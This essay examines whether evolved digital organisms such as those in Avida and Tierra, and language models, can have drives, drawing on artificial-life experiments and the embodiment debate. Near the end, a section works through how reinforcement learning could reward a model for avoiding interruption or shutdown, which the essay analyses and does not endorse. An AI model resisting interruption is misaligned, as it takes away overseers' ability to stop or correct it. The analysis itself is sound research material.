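Some evolved neural networks behave as if they wanted to stay alive. Schmidgall and Hays (2021), in *Evolutionary Self-Replication as a Mechanism for Producing Artificial Intelligence*, placed small networks in a row of cells. At every time step, the software had some chance of putting an altered copy of each network in a neighbouring cell, if that cell was empty. The networks received no reward or score, but a network disappeared when it "died", which the researchers defined separately for each task.

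In the first task, a network controlled a cart with a pole balanced on it and died if the pole tipped too far. The first 200 networks lasted about 100 steps on average. After about 300, a network appeared that never dropped the pole, and its descendants soon filled the row. Deaths then stopped, and since a copy needs an empty cell, reproduction must have stopped as well, and selection with it.

The results in old video games were odder. In *Pong*, a network died when its opponent scored a point. The successful networks held the paddle in a spot to which the opponent always returned the ball, so the game went on forever without a winner. In *Space Invaders*, destroying the last alien ended both the game and the network's life, so networks evolved that shot every alien but one and then dodged its fire.

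Networks that shot the last alien disappeared sooner and left fewer copies, which explains why these networks spared it, though an observer could easily say they wanted to live. The *Pong* networks show that such behaviour may need very little sensing, since a paddle that stays still responds to nothing. It would presumably fail against an opponent programmed differently. Balancing a pole is a better example of behaviour that adjusts to a sensed state, because the network must keep correcting the cart's position.

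In these experiments, programs leave more copies by avoiding death, which was one of the things missing from the Avida studies. Schmidgall and Hays specified the conditions for death but did not reward any particular way of avoiding it. They also report the first solution from each task, which makes it less likely that they picked the most lifelike results. However, they mostly describe behaviour and do not compare these networks with ones whose survival did not affect how many copies they left.

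### Counting steps along a trail

Avida programs that run different code depending on what they sense behave much like an animal responding to its surroundings.

Grabowski, Bryson and colleagues (2013), in *A Case Study of the De Novo Evolution of a Complex Odometric Behavior*, studied programs that could respond to their surroundings. They gave each Avida program its own grid with a path of food cells, along with instructions for sensing the current cell, turning and stepping forward. Sensing returned 0 for food, 2 for a cell where the path turned right, 4 for a left turn and −1 for an empty cell. Each step along the path doubled a bonus to the program's speed, unless a step into an empty cell cancelled it. Two of the four paths turned only right and two turned only left, and each program got one at random.

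The researchers ran 50 populations of up to 3,600 programs, starting from a program that could only copy itself. In the lineage they traced, a mutation that made the program move appeared within seven generations and nearly doubled its fitness. Sensing evolved later. By the end, programs in this lineage skipped two instructions when they sensed a right turn and four when they sensed a left turn, so they moved differently in each case.

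This population also evolved a program that could turn back at the end of right-turn paths without stepping off them, which the researchers had not thought possible. A program cannot sense the end of a path without stepping off it, so at least one step into an empty cell had seemed unavoidable. The evolved program avoided that step by counting its steps and turning back before it left the path. On left-turn paths, it still took exactly one step into an empty cell.

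The counting relied on a coincidence. The program repeated a loop that moved it forward and added one to a counter, until the counter matched a stored number. That number was 128 because one instruction recorded its own position in the program. The counter started at 1, so the loop ended after 127 steps. Both right-turn paths happened to have 127 steps after their third turn. The instruction had reached position 128 around generation 9,625, when a mutation inserted another instruction ahead of the loop.

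Grabowski and colleagues then tested the program on paths its ancestors had never encountered. When they lengthened the end of a right-turn path, the program turned back too early and missed the extra food. On a left-turn path, it took the first turn in the wrong direction and never copied itself. On a long, unfamiliar right-turn path, it got stuck in the counting loop and never copied itself, even though it seemed to do perfectly, following the whole trail and stopping one step past the end.

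The intentional stance is a poor way to predict this program's behaviour. Someone who assumed that the program wanted food would be wrong about the lengthened path, and someone who assumed that it wanted copies of itself would be wrong about the unfamiliar paths. Someone who read the code could predict all three results. The program adjusts its behaviour to what it senses, but only in ways that worked on its ancestors' paths.

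### Learning which way to turn

Pontes, Mobley and colleagues (2020), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Associative Learning*, used similar trails but made it impossible for a program to inherit the right response to a turn. Each time a program started on a trail, the software chose two random numbers between 1 and 100, one to mark right turns and the other to mark left turns. The numbers stayed the same for that program's life, and the program could learn which was which only by trying.

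A program gained a point for each food cell it visited and lost a point for each step into an empty cell. Its score was this total divided by the number of food cells on the trail. A program that visited 95 of a trail's 100 food cells and stepped off 10 times scored 85%. The score determined how fast a program's offspring ran, but the program could not sense its score. Each population started from a program that did nothing except reproduce, using a single ready-made instruction.

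The most successful programs that did not learn always turned the same way first. If that led to an empty cell, they stepped back and turned the other way. Pontes and colleagues called this error recovery. These programs made the same mistake throughout their lives and typically scored between 78% and 84%. Programs that learned made the mistake early, stored the number they had responded to incorrectly, and turned correctly after that. They scored up to 99% or slightly more.

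The first experiment varied how predictable the start of the trail was, with 50 populations for each version.

| Start of the trail | Populations that could finish it | Of these, learned | Did not learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| First turn always right | 18 | 3 | 15 |
| First turn left, second turn right | 13 | 5 | 8 |
| First turns predictable from the number of cells before them | 23 | 3 | 20 |
| First turns unpredictable | 0 | 0 | 0 |

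Learning would have been just as useful on the unpredictable trails, but no population there got past the first turn. The predictable starts let programs first evolve simpler abilities that learning later depended on, such as sensing a cue and stepping back from an empty cell. In one lineage, a single mutation turned error recovery into learning and raised the score from 81% to 98%. The program already had code for storing a number, but that code had not affected the score until the mutation connected it to the step that corrected mistakes.

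In a second experiment, the researchers swapped the meanings of the two numbers near the end of each trail. Of 900 populations, 18 evolved some ability to learn the new meanings. In 10 of these, programs could handle any number of swaps, and even new numbers, although their ancestors had met only one swap in a lifetime. Where the meanings never changed, some lineages that could relearn eventually lost that ability and learned only once.

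The intentional stance predicts the behavior of these 10 populations better than that of the step-counting program. Describing one of their programs as looking for food and finding out which signal leads there correctly predicts what it does on new trails with new signals. Such populations were rare, partly because error recovery already worked so well that learning added only a modest advantage.

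Pontes and colleagues also say that an "intrinsic value system" evolved in these programs. When a learning program enters an empty cell, it backs away and links the experience to the cue that led there, so in effect it treats the cell as bad. The "value" consists of backing away and storing the cue, and the researchers note that no separate part of the program decides what is good or bad. This behavior steers learning, and the researchers did not write it, but calling it a value adds little to a description of the code.

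The trails have another weakness as evidence against the embodiment thesis. A program with a position, a direction and food to collect has a modelled body, though not a physical one. Someone who thinks drives depend on bodies could say that these behaviours evolved because the researchers simulated part of what a body does.

### An inherited signal of good and bad

The only feedback selection gives an individual is its number of offspring by the end of its life, which comes too late to learn from. An animal's senses provide information all the time, but they indicate only indirectly how well it is doing. According to the survey *Learning and evolution*, evolution may enable individuals to turn this sensory information into their own reinforcement signals.

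In *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, Ackley and Littman (1992) simulated a world where natural selection was the only feedback. Each agent had two neural networks. One chose the agent's actions, and the other trained the first by evaluating the results. Populations that both evolved and learned more often lasted to the end of the simulation than populations that did only one.

This is direct evidence that an inherited signal can help a population survive. But Batali and Grundy pointed out in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation* (1996) that Ackley and Littman had made the evaluation fairly easy. Each agent's evaluating network received its "health" and "energy" as inputs, and the same two quantities determined which agents died and which reproduced. Selection only had to favor networks that rated more of each as good. Because the agents had health and energy, they also had modelled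 bodies.

Batali and Grundy therefore built worlds without food, maps or health. A world had 16 numbered states, each worth −1, 0 or +1 to an agent's fitness, and four actions that led from one state to another. They deliberately did not separate an agent's internal condition from its surroundings, because marking off a body would have hinted at which features affected fitness. In one of their designs, an agent learned as follows:

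1. The action network received the number of the current state and chose an action, partly at random.
2. The action led to a new state, which the evaluation network received. It produced a number between 0 and 1.
3. If that number was above 0.5, a learning rule made the action network more likely to choose the same action in the same state. Otherwise it made that choice less likely.

The evaluation network did not change during an agent's life. Offspring inherited the starting settings of both networks, with random changes, but nothing their parents had learned. No agent received the fitness value of a state. If an agent's evaluation network rated harmful states highly, the agent learned to seek them out and left fewer offspring.

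The table gives the average fitness per action after 200 generations for populations of 60 agents. In one round, an agent goes through all 16 states.

| World | No learning | 100 rounds of learning | 500 rounds of learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| count-flip | 0.685 | 0.598 | 0.627 |
| mod-inc | 0.447 | 0.461 | 0.499 |
| small-world | 0.441 | 0.576 | 0.632 |

Learning clearly helped only in small-world. There, a state was worth +1 if its number was divisible by 4, −1 if dividing by 4 left a remainder of 1, and 0 otherwise. It was fairly easy to evolve a network that recognised good states, but harder to evolve the right action for every state directly. Evolution could supply the evaluations, and the agent could use them to learn the actions. One agent from generation 200 began life choosing action 0 almost everywhere, even where it led to states worth −1. After learning, it chose almost optimally.

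The evolved evaluations differed from the fitness values. In small-world the correlation between them was just over 0.7 by generation 200, and in the other two worlds it was much lower. Batali and Grundy found that the distortions often made successful behaviour more likely. So selection can reward one thing and produce a signal that favours something slightly different.

The signal can also become less necessary over generations. In a related design, agents in generation 400 did better at birth than agents in generation 20 did after 100 rounds of learning. Once a population shares a good signal, selection favours agents whose inherited actions are close to those they would learn from it, because they spend less time learning. The psychologist James Mark Baldwin suggested in 1896 that learning could guide evolution in this way.

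Batali and Grundy's agents are a modest counterexample to the embodiment thesis, if the thesis covers inherited signals of good and bad. Selection determined what each agent's evaluation network treated as good, but the researchers wrote the fitness values and supplied both the network and the learning rule connected to it. Ackley and Littman used natural selection instead of a written score, but their agents had simulated bodies. An experiment that combined natural selection with a world as abstract as Batali and Grundy's would be stronger evidence than either.

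### Rewards for something other than success

Later work found larger differences between what a signal rewards and what counts as success. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010) searched through many reward functions, which are rules that assign a learning agent rewards for what happens to it, to find those whose agents ate the most over a lifetime. In one of their worlds, boxes contained food only during the second half of an agent's life. The best reward functions also rewarded agents for opening boxes, so agents practised on empty boxes and had the skill when food appeared. Agents rewarded only for eating would have had nothing to learn from until then.

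*Human-level performance in 3D multiplayer games with population-based reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg et al., 2019) describes a population of 30 agents that learned to play capture the flag. Each agent learned from its own internal rewards for events such as picking up a flag. Weaker agents periodically copied the settings of stronger ones, including these rewards, with small random changes. Rewards therefore spread when the agents that had them won more, but the agents learned from events that happened far more often than a win.

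In both studies, people chose what counted as success and the agents moved around in a simulated space, so the results add little evidence that drives need no body. They do help explain how an agent could come to favour something, such as opening a box, that contributes to success only under certain conditions.

### Representing an outcome and wanting it

Desire usually involves some idea of what one wants. Among these experiments, another of Batali and Grundy's designs comes closest to this. Before acting, an agent used one network to predict the state each action would lead to, and its evaluation network to score the predictions. It then tended to choose the highest-scoring action. With 500 rounds of learning, these agents averaged 0.545 in small-world, compared with 0.383 for agents of the same design that could not learn.

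These agents represented a possible outcome and acted on their evaluation of it, which is part of having a desire. But the researchers built this arrangement, and evolution and learning only adjusted the numbers inside it. The agents also predicted only one step ahead. Batali and Grundy called such agents goal-directed only in a very limited sense and thought that cognitive terms could apply to their models only as metaphors. That seems right, because an agent that compares four predicted states has no lasting aim that it could try to reach in different ways.

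Nothing in these experiments suggests that the programs feel anything. Grabowski and colleagues could explain their program's behaviour one instruction at a time without referring to feeling. This does not prove that the program felt nothing, because a complete account of a rat's nerve cells might not mention feeling either. There are other reasons to think rats feel hunger, including the many similarities between their brains and ours, but there are no such reasons for evolved programs. Some philosophers also argue that nothing can matter to a system that does not have to keep itself in existence.

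## Do digital organisms really lack a body and a metabolism?

A thermostat still exists after someone switches it off, but an animal that stops breathing and digesting soon dies and decomposes. The philosopher Hans Jonas thought this difference separates organisms from machines, and wrote: "The organism has to keep going, because to be going is its very existence." The neuroscientist Anil Seth quotes this line in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), where he argues that perhaps only living things can be conscious.

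The strongest case that drives need a living body is based on Jonas's idea. If he was right, selection could give a program many useful traits without making anything matter to it. But programs also use energy, compete for space and disappear when other programs overwrite them, so they may have some of the important features of a body.

### Why food matters to a bacterium

An organism constantly loses matter and has to replace it from outside. In a passage that Sims (2022) quotes in *Self-Concern Across Scales*, Jonas wrote that this need turns living things towards the world. Food is good for an animal because the animal would stop existing without it, and nobody has to assign the animal the goal of eating.

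In the 1970s, the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela described this kind of self-maintenance more exactly. They called a system autopoietic, or self-producing, if its processes make both the components that keep those processes running and the boundary around them. For example, a cell's chemistry builds the membrane that holds the chemistry together. Seth contrasts this with a factory, which makes cars but not itself.

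Autopoiesis is all or nothing, since a cell either keeps itself going or does not. The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo pointed out that this doesn't explain why some conditions are better than others for a cell that is still alive. He added that an organism must detect when it is approaching the limits of what it can survive and move away from them. Di Paolo and the philosopher Evan Thompson call an organism's processes precarious because each would run down without support from the others. They use "sense-making" to mean the way such an organism responds to things as good or bad for it. One of Thompson's examples is a bacterium swimming towards sucrose, which is food only in relation to an organism that can live on it. A program can respond just as reliably to a rising number, but on this view the number is not food for it.

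Di Paolo's addition of regulation is important because it excludes things like candle flames. A flame draws in wax and oxygen and goes out if it stops, so it is precarious, but it does nothing to avoid going out, and nobody thinks it has a drive to burn. Regulation doesn't exclude programs, however, because software is good at detecting changes and responding to them. The argument therefore has to rely on precariousness to exclude them.

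Jonas's contrast between organisms and machines is also less sharp than it appears. Frozen spores may stop all their chemistry and restart it when conditions improve, much like a machine switched off and on. Maturana and Varela held that any interruption of autopoiesis is death. The philosopher Margaret Boden disagrees in *Is Metabolism Necessary?* (1998), noting that people do not call a spore dead if it can still revive.

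Some researchers have applied the argument to building machines. Man and Damasio (2019), in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, object that people usually define intelligence as achieving goals without asking whose goals they are. They propose robots that keep their own bodies within safe limits, as organisms do, and so have self-preservation as a goal of their own. They suggest that, under certain conditions, such robots might acquire motivation and something equivalent to feeling. Sims makes a similar point with an imaginary robot that recognises threatening dogs 99% of the time but does nothing to avoid being damaged by one.

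Seth thinks the connection between minds and self-maintenance goes deeper than a robot's need to avoid damage. Neurons have to keep themselves alive while they process signals, and the two jobs overlap. Some of their electrical pulses appear to protect them from a build-up of harmful oxygen compounds. A computer program, by contrast, can run on different hardware and give the same result. Seth's argument concerns consciousness, though, and he says it may be wrong. It supports the embodiment thesis for felt desires but is much less relevant to drives that involve no feeling.

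### A handwritten twin

On this view, selection explains how a program got a trait but doesn't make anything matter to the program. If someone typed out the code of Tierra's 45-instruction parasite, the copy would run the same instructions as an evolved parasite and behave the same way. According to the selected-effect account, only the evolved parasite's code has a function, because only its ancestors went through selection. But if nothing is at stake for the typed copy, it is hard to see how a different history could put something at stake for the evolved one.

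This is a good argument against the view that a history of selection is enough to make a program care about something. It is a weaker argument against the claim that selection creates drives, because that claim is about how a program came to be organised as it is. If the handwritten parasite had a drive, a programmer would have put it there, but selection would still explain the drive in the evolved parasite.

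Maturana and Varela also put self-maintenance before selection in the history of life. As Boden explains, they thought the first cells might not have been able to reproduce. Reproduction could have begun when some outside force broke a cell in two and both halves survived. If so, and if a cell that has to maintain itself has needs, then needs existed before selection among cells. That would count against the claim that drives require selection, but only if having needs is enough for having drives.

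### Three senses of metabolism

Boden's question was whether purely virtual creatures could be alive. She found that most of the properties people use to define life, such as self-organisation, reproduction and evolution, are arguably abstract enough for a program to have. Metabolism was the obvious exception, and she distinguished three senses of the word:

1. **Energy dependence.** The system exists only while it has a supply of energy.
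2. **An individual energy supply.** Each creature receives or collects a finite amount of energy and spends it by acting. It dies when it can get no more.
3. **Self-building.** The creature uses energy and matter to build and maintain its own body. This requires chemical processes that convert energy, store it and release it.

Tierra and Avida depend on energy, since unplugging the computer destroys their programs. Any other running program, including a spreadsheet, depends on energy too, so Boden thinks this dependence is much less than what people normally mean by metabolism. A volcano also depends on energy, but it does not save or budget any.

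Many artificial-life programs contain creatures with energy levels that fall as they act and rise as they eat. Boden counts these as simulations of an individual energy supply, because the creatures store no actual energy. Elmer and Elsie, the robot "tortoises" that Grey Walter described in 1950, stored energy in batteries, which they used to move around, and stopped what they were doing to recharge. Robots like these could count as alive if metabolism meant only having an individual energy supply.

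Boden discusses Tierra but not Avida, though her reasoning applies to both. Processor time is a harder case than a simulated creature's energy level because it is a real resource. When Avida gives one program twice the speed of another, the hardware does twice as much work for it, using real electricity. The New Atlantis quotes a description of Avida's programs in which they "compete for energy" and have a "computational metabolism".

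Programs in Tierra and Avida compete for processor time, which is a real resource, but they don't have an individual energy supply in Boden's sense. In the standard set-ups, a program cannot save processor time for later, and it does not die from using too much. Tierra's reaper deletes mainly old programs, and a newborn program in Avida overwrites whatever was in its cell.

Digital organisms are even further from building themselves. Ray's ancestor program copies itself but never replaces any of its own instructions. Its code does need maintenance, because ordinary computer memory stores each bit as a small electric charge that leaks away, but the hardware restores these charges many times a second, whether or not the program is running. The computer also sets where each program's block of memory begins and ends. Maturana and Varela did not count a self-sustaining set of chemical reactions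 in a container as autopoietic, because the container supplied the boundary, and they would presumably say the same about a block of memory.

Boden holds that self-building is essential to life, so she concludes that virtual creatures are not alive. She considers the reply that biologists could drop metabolism from the list of essential properties, since such lists change. She thinks biology gives no reason to drop it, and that the only motive would be a prior belief that life is an abstract pattern, which is the point in dispute.

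That is a reasonable answer to people who want to redefine life to include programs. But Boden's conclusion is about life, and it applies to drives only if drives require life. Jonas and Thompson argue for something like that premise, while Boden's paper doesn't try to defend it. She doesn't require life to be carbon-based, and would accept an artificial creature with an unfamiliar chemistry as alive if it really metabolised.

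### Real learning and simulated eating

Boden calls virtual creatures simulations, while many Avida researchers say their programs are real instances of evolution. Both can be right, because Boden's claim is about metabolism and theirs is about evolution. *Introduction to Digital Evolution* points out that evolution works under different constraints in plants and animals, yet nobody would call evolution in plants a simulation of evolution in animals.

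Boden makes a similar distinction within the computer game *Creatures*, whose small animals, called norns, each have a simulated brain of 1,000 neurons and a body chemistry of 255 invented substances. Boden says that words such as "eat" and "hungry" strictly need quotation marks when they describe norns, but "learn" does not. A norn has no actual glucose to digest, but its experience really does change its behaviour.

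Seth's test for such cases is whether computation is enough to produce the thing in question. A computer that simulates a storm produces no rain, but a simulated calculator really adds, a counterexample included in a discussion of *Contra Anil Seth on AI consciousness*. Computation is enough for evolution, because programs can meet Lewontin's conditions for it. It is not enough for self-building metabolism, because that is defined in terms of matter and energy.

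In *Models, simulations, instantiations, and evidence*, the philosopher Robert Pennock argues that practical purposes determine which properties are relevant, so the line between a simulation and an instance can change with context. On this view, Avida can be real evolution for a biologist testing a theory of selection but only a simulation for someone studying how cells use energy.

Whether a computer can have a drive or only simulate one depends on what "drive" means. Computation is enough if the word means behaviour that adjusts to a sensed state, or an inherited signal that steers learning, but it would not be enough if a drive by definition belongs to a body that builds itself.

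### A simulated cell that repairs itself

Tierra's programs might seem to fail the test of autopoiesis only because Ray didn't design them to maintain themselves. In 1977 Milan Zeleny published a simulation that did have this kind of organisation. As Boden describes it, simulated molecules moved around a grid under about twenty rules, and a cell formed as follows:

1. A catalyst met two units of raw material and turned them into a link.
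2. Links joined into chains, and eventually a chain closed into a membrane around the catalyst.
3. Raw material could pass through the membrane, but catalysts and loose links could not, so production continued inside.
4. When part of the membrane broke down, links could join again to close the gap.

Zeleny's simulated cell built and repaired its own boundary, which no program in Tierra does. But Zeleny, Maturana and Varela did not consider it alive, because the process did not take place in physical space.

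Critics can therefore make two separate objections to digital organisms: that programs such as Tierra's do not maintain themselves, which a designer could fix, and that they are software, which no redesign could change.

The membrane in Zeleny's simulation doesn't hold any part of the computer together. If it breaks, the memory that records it is as stable as before. In a real cell, a broken membrane lets out the chemicals that the cell needs to repair it. This difference is a better reason to distinguish the simulation from a cell than the fact that the simulation is software, because a defender of software can reply that a computer is a physical thing, so anything that happens in it happens in physical space.

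### What the experiments remove and what they keep

The table shows which features of a living body digital organisms lack and which they keep in some form.

| Feature of a living body | In Tierra and Avida |
|---|---|
| Chemistry and tissue | Absent |
| A boundary that the organism builds | Absent; the software assigns memory to each program |
| Repair of the organism's own parts | Absent; the hardware preserves the code |
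| Competition for scarce resources | Present; programs compete for memory and processor time |
| Risk of destruction | Present; the reaper deletes programs or newborns overwrite them |
| Dependence on outside energy | Present; the computer needs electricity |

The experiments show that exploitation, resistance and other drive-like traits can evolve without chemistry, tissue or self-built boundaries. But the programs competed for scarce resources and could be destroyed, so the view that drives come from this insecurity can also explain the results.

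A system is precarious if it ceases to exist unless it keeps acting. An individual program in ordinary Avida is at risk of destruction but is not precarious, because an idle program does not decay and stays in its cell until a neighbour's offspring overwrites it. Its line of descent is precarious, however, since a type that stops copying itself will eventually disappear.

Each network that Schmidgall and Hays evolved to balance a pole is precarious, since it lasts only while it keeps the pole up. Core War warriors come fairly close to this, because their code can help them survive attacks. These two experiments produced much of the clearest evidence of self-preservation in digital evolution, which might suggest that precariousness is the important factor.

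But in both experiments, selection also favoured programs that survived, because they left more copies or scored higher. Precariousness and selection for survival were both present, so the results can't show whether selection would have produced similar behaviour without the danger.

The better-controlled experiments do not separate selection from the danger of dying either. Vostinar and colleagues varied whether self-destruction helped a program's relatives, but programs in every population could still be overwritten by newborns. The comparison therefore shows the effect of selection only on programs that could die. Evidence from animals has the same limitation, because their ancestors all faced both selection and the danger of dying.

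### Varying selection and risk separately

An experiment with four groups of populations could separate the two. All four would start with the same ancestor, the same language and the same mutation rate. Each program would have a store that drains as it runs, and it could refill the store by collecting a resource. The groups would differ only in two rules:

- **Risk.** In two groups, the software deletes a program when its store is empty. In the other two, an empty store does no damage, and every program runs for the same fixed number of steps.
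- **Selection.** In two groups, programs leave more offspring the longer they keep their stores at least half full. In the other two, the software chooses parents by lottery. It saves every program's code at birth, so a program that dies early is as likely to become a parent as any other.

Saving the code at birth matters because programs that died early would otherwise leave fewer offspring, which would reintroduce selection into a group that is supposed to have none.

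The two rules give four combinations, one for each group of programs. After many generations, researchers would put programs from all four groups in the same test world and measure whether the programs collected more of the resource when their stores were low.

| | No risk of deletion | Risk of deletion |
|---|---|---|
| **No selection** | Collecting when low should be rare | Collecting when low would become common only if risk could produce it without selection |
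| **Selection** | Collecting when low would become common if selection is enough without risk | Collecting when low should become common on either view |

The group with selection but no risk matters most. If its programs managed their stores as well as those that could be deleted, the risk of deletion would not be necessary for this behaviour. If only the programs with both selection and risk did so, that would support the embodiment thesis, although researchers would have to check that selection was equally strong in both groups.

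The group with risk but no selection would probably evolve nothing useful, because mutation would keep changing the code and nothing would preserve the improvements. That result would not count against the embodiment thesis, because its defenders say that precariousness is necessary for a drive and need not say that it is sufficient.

The design has two drawbacks. The software has to copy the programs, because letting them copy themselves introduces selection. The researchers also have to write the rule that rewards a full store, so the experiment provides little evidence about which drives would evolve without a written scoring rule. It tests only whether danger makes a difference when everything else is the same.

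Critics could also object that the groups without risk are not completely safe. The software would have to discard each generation at the end of its fixed run, because 1,000 programs that doubled every generation would otherwise number more than a billion after 20 generations. But it would discard every program regardless of what the program had done, so no program would have to keep acting to stay in existence.

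Batali and Grundy's agents come close to the group with selection but no risk, because they reproduced according to a score the researchers had written and no state in their abstract worlds could kill them. They still evolved inherited signals of good and bad, which suggests that such signals can evolve without danger to the individual. But the experiment had no comparison group of agents that could die, so it doesn't show whether danger would have changed the signals.

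A follower of Jonas could accept any result from the four groups and still deny that the programs had drives. They could argue that programs that never faced danger might manage their stores perfectly with nothing at stake for them. This position is consistent, but it makes the embodiment thesis a claim about something other than behaviour, so behavioural experiments could neither support nor refute it.

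### How much counts as a body

A strict version of the embodiment thesis requires self-building chemistry. By that standard, digital organisms certainly lack a body, and the only remaining question is whether what evolved in them counts as a drive. But the same standard excludes the robots that Man and Damasio hope will have motives of their own, unless those robots build and maintain their own material. Seth says robots could have real needs for energy and repair without being autopoietic, or self-producing.

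If processor time counts as metabolism and a block of memory counts as a body, the thesis that drives require a body and a metabolism no longer excludes software, because every running program uses both. A critic who uses these loose definitions to dismiss the evidence from digital organisms cannot consistently use strict ones to argue that AI systems cannot have drives because they have no bodies.

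A more plausible thesis, between these two, is that a system's own activity must keep it in existence, whatever it is made of. Sims leaves room for this by suggesting that machines may need processes that work like those of living things but are not identical to them. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, argues that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. *Diverse Intelligence*, another response to Seth, argues that there are very unlikely to be convincing limits on which materials can support consciousness, partly because a system can have a body in an unconventional kind of space.

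The pole-balancing networks seem to meet this requirement, since they last only as long as they keep acting. An embodiment theorist can reply that their danger is artificial, because Schmidgall and Hays chose the rule that a fallen pole means death and could have removed it without changing the network. An animal starves because of what its body is made of, with no separate rule to remove. This difference is real, and it explains why Sims objects that designers choose what counts as fitness in evolutionary algorithms.

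But an animal's drives do not follow its bodily needs very closely either. Hungry rats will work for saccharin, which tastes sweet but gives them no energy. They find the taste rewarding because sweetness was a reliable sign of food for their ancestors. An embodiment theorist can answer that sweetness would never have become rewarding if those ancestors had not needed to eat. That seems right, but it makes the need part of the history of selection and no longer requires each drive to serve the present needs of the body that has it.

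## How does training a neural network differ from evolving a digital organism?

Every digital organism in Tierra and Avida descends from programs that copied themselves. A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, is instead a single network that software adjusts repeatedly, and it never copies itself. Whether it could acquire drives as evolved programs do depends on what these adjustments favour.

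### How developers make a language model

A language model is a neural network that takes text as input and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, numbers that set how strongly each unit in the network affects the others. Large models have billions of parameters.

Developers start with random parameters and a huge collection of text, most of it written by people. In the first stage, called pretraining, the model predicts the next token of a passage, and software calculates a penalty, called the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that gave that token a 20% chance has a loss of 1.61, and one that gave it a 25% chance has a loss of 1.39.

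Gradient descent then changes every parameter slightly. Erden and Faltings (2025), in *Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation*, give the rule, which in words is

new value = old value − learning rate × slope of the loss.

The slope is how fast the loss rises as a parameter rises. If the slope is 2 and the learning rate is 0.01, the parameter falls by 0.02.

The second stage is reinforcement learning, usually after some training on example answers. The model attempts tasks, such as solving a maths problem, and each attempt receives a reward. The software then makes the choices in well-rewarded attempts more likely. In one widely used method, the model writes several answers to the same question, and the software compares their rewards.

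| | Tierra | Avida | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What varies | Code, through random changes | Code, through random changes | Answers to the same task; the software calculates how to change the parameters |
| What later versions inherit | The parent's code, with any mutations | The parent's code, with any mutations | The parameters, after each adjustment |
| Who does the copying | The programs | The programs | Nobody during ordinary training; people copy the finished model |
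| What earns a score | Nothing | Logic tasks, if the experimenter rewards them | Predicting text, then answers or finished tasks |
| What counts as death | Deletion by the reaper | Being overwritten by a newborn | No close equivalent; training can overwrite parameters, and developers can discard a version |
| Starting point | A handwritten self-copier | A handwritten self-copier | Random parameters, then human text |

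The difference in copying matters most for self-preservation. A program in Tierra that doesn't copy itself leaves no descendants, whereas a language model's parameters carry over to the next training step whether it did well or badly, and a failed attempt contributes to the next adjustment. People also copy finished models, but whether that amounts to natural selection is a separate question.

Neural networks and digital organisms also lose old abilities in different ways. When developers train a network on a new task, it often loses its ability to do an old one. Erden and Faltings explain that training adjusts the parameters to lower the loss only on the new task, so nothing protects the ones the old task relied on. In Avida, programs mostly lost unused abilities through mutations that built up by chance. A drive-like trait that a network acquired early could therefore disappear quickly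 if later training changed the parameters behind it.

The biggest difference is the starting point. Ray's ancestor program contained instructions for copying itself but no information about the world. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* points out that pretraining gives models human concepts such as honesty and helpfulness very early, which makes those concepts more likely to shape their motives. The essay acknowledges that a model can understand a concept without being motivated by it. But human text also contains many descriptions of people and fictional machines trying to survive, so a model could learn to imitate self-preservation without any training that rewarded it.

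### When training rewards avoiding interruption

Reinforcement learning can also reward self-preservation without anyone intending it. Suppose a model attempts tasks on a computer, earning a reward of 1 for each task it finishes and 0 otherwise, and something interrupts 10% of its attempts. If the model accepts the interruptions and finishes every other task, its average reward is 0.9. If it finds a way to prevent them and finishes every task, its average reward is 1.0.

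The simplest reinforcement learning method, called a policy gradient, changes a parameter θ after each attempt by

learning rate × (reward − baseline) × slope of ln(probability of the chosen action).

The baseline is usually close to the average reward, so better-than-average attempts make their actions more probable and worse-than-average ones make them less probable. The slope is the rate at which the logarithm of the action's probability changes as θ rises.

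In this small example, θ alone sets the probability *p* that the model avoids interruption, with *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The slope is 1 − *p* if the model avoids interruption and −*p* if it complies. The table assumes that *p* starts at 1%, the baseline is 0.9 and the learning rate is 1.

| What happens | Share of attempts | Reward minus baseline | Change in θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model avoids interruption and finishes | 1% | +0.1 | +0.099 |
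| The model complies and finishes | 89.1% | +0.1 | −0.001 |
| The model complies and something interrupts it | 9.9% | −0.9 | +0.009 |

The changes from the two kinds of compliant attempt cancel out on average. The rare attempts that avoid interruption leave a net change of about +0.001 per attempt, so avoidance slowly becomes more common. Nobody wrote a reward for avoiding interruption, but avoidance leads to more reward because interruption prevents the model from finishing.

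Small changes to the set-up reverse or remove this pressure. If avoiding interruption makes the model fail 15% of its tasks, the average reward for avoidance is 0.85 and training discourages it. If interruption never occurs in training, both choices average 1.0, so training favors neither. The same is true if the software excludes interrupted attempts from the calculation, because the remaining compliant attempts all earn 1.

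A model could still resist interruption without this pressure. For example, training that rewards persistence might lead it to treat an interruption as another obstacle, even though the policy gradient itself would not favour avoiding interruption. Shutdown experiments can test whether models treat interruptions this way.

In Ray's Tierra, any trait that delayed a program's deletion and gave it time to make more copies would spread without a score to reward it, although the programs could do little to delay deletion. Reinforcement learning favors behavior that makes an agent last longer only if that behavior brings more reward.

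Starting with a rarer behaviour also slows the policy gradient much more than it slows selection. If selection gave carriers of a trait the same advantage, 1.0 to 0.9, the trait would grow from 1% of a population to half in about 44 generations. The policy gradient takes about 1,080 average updates to raise avoidance from 1% to 50%. A generation and an update are different units, so comparing 44 with 1,080 means little. From 0.1%, however, selection needs about 66 generations, 1.5 times as many, while the policy gradient needs about 10,100 updates, more than nine times as many.

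The policy gradient is slow at first for two reasons. The model seldom tries a rare behaviour, and when it does, the change in θ barely raises a probability that is close to zero. Selection has only the first problem. Real training methods are more elaborate than this example, and a model's parameters affect many behaviours at once, but the example suggests why pretraining matters. If human text already makes a model somewhat likely to avoid interruption, rewards can reinforce that behaviour much sooner.

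### Evolution as noisy gradient descent

Random mutation followed by selection seems very different from calculating slopes, but the two can have nearly the same effect. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, proved this for a simple procedure:

1. Calculate the network's loss.
2. Add a small random number to every parameter.
3. Keep the changed network if its loss is no higher. Otherwise go back to the old one.
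4. Repeat.

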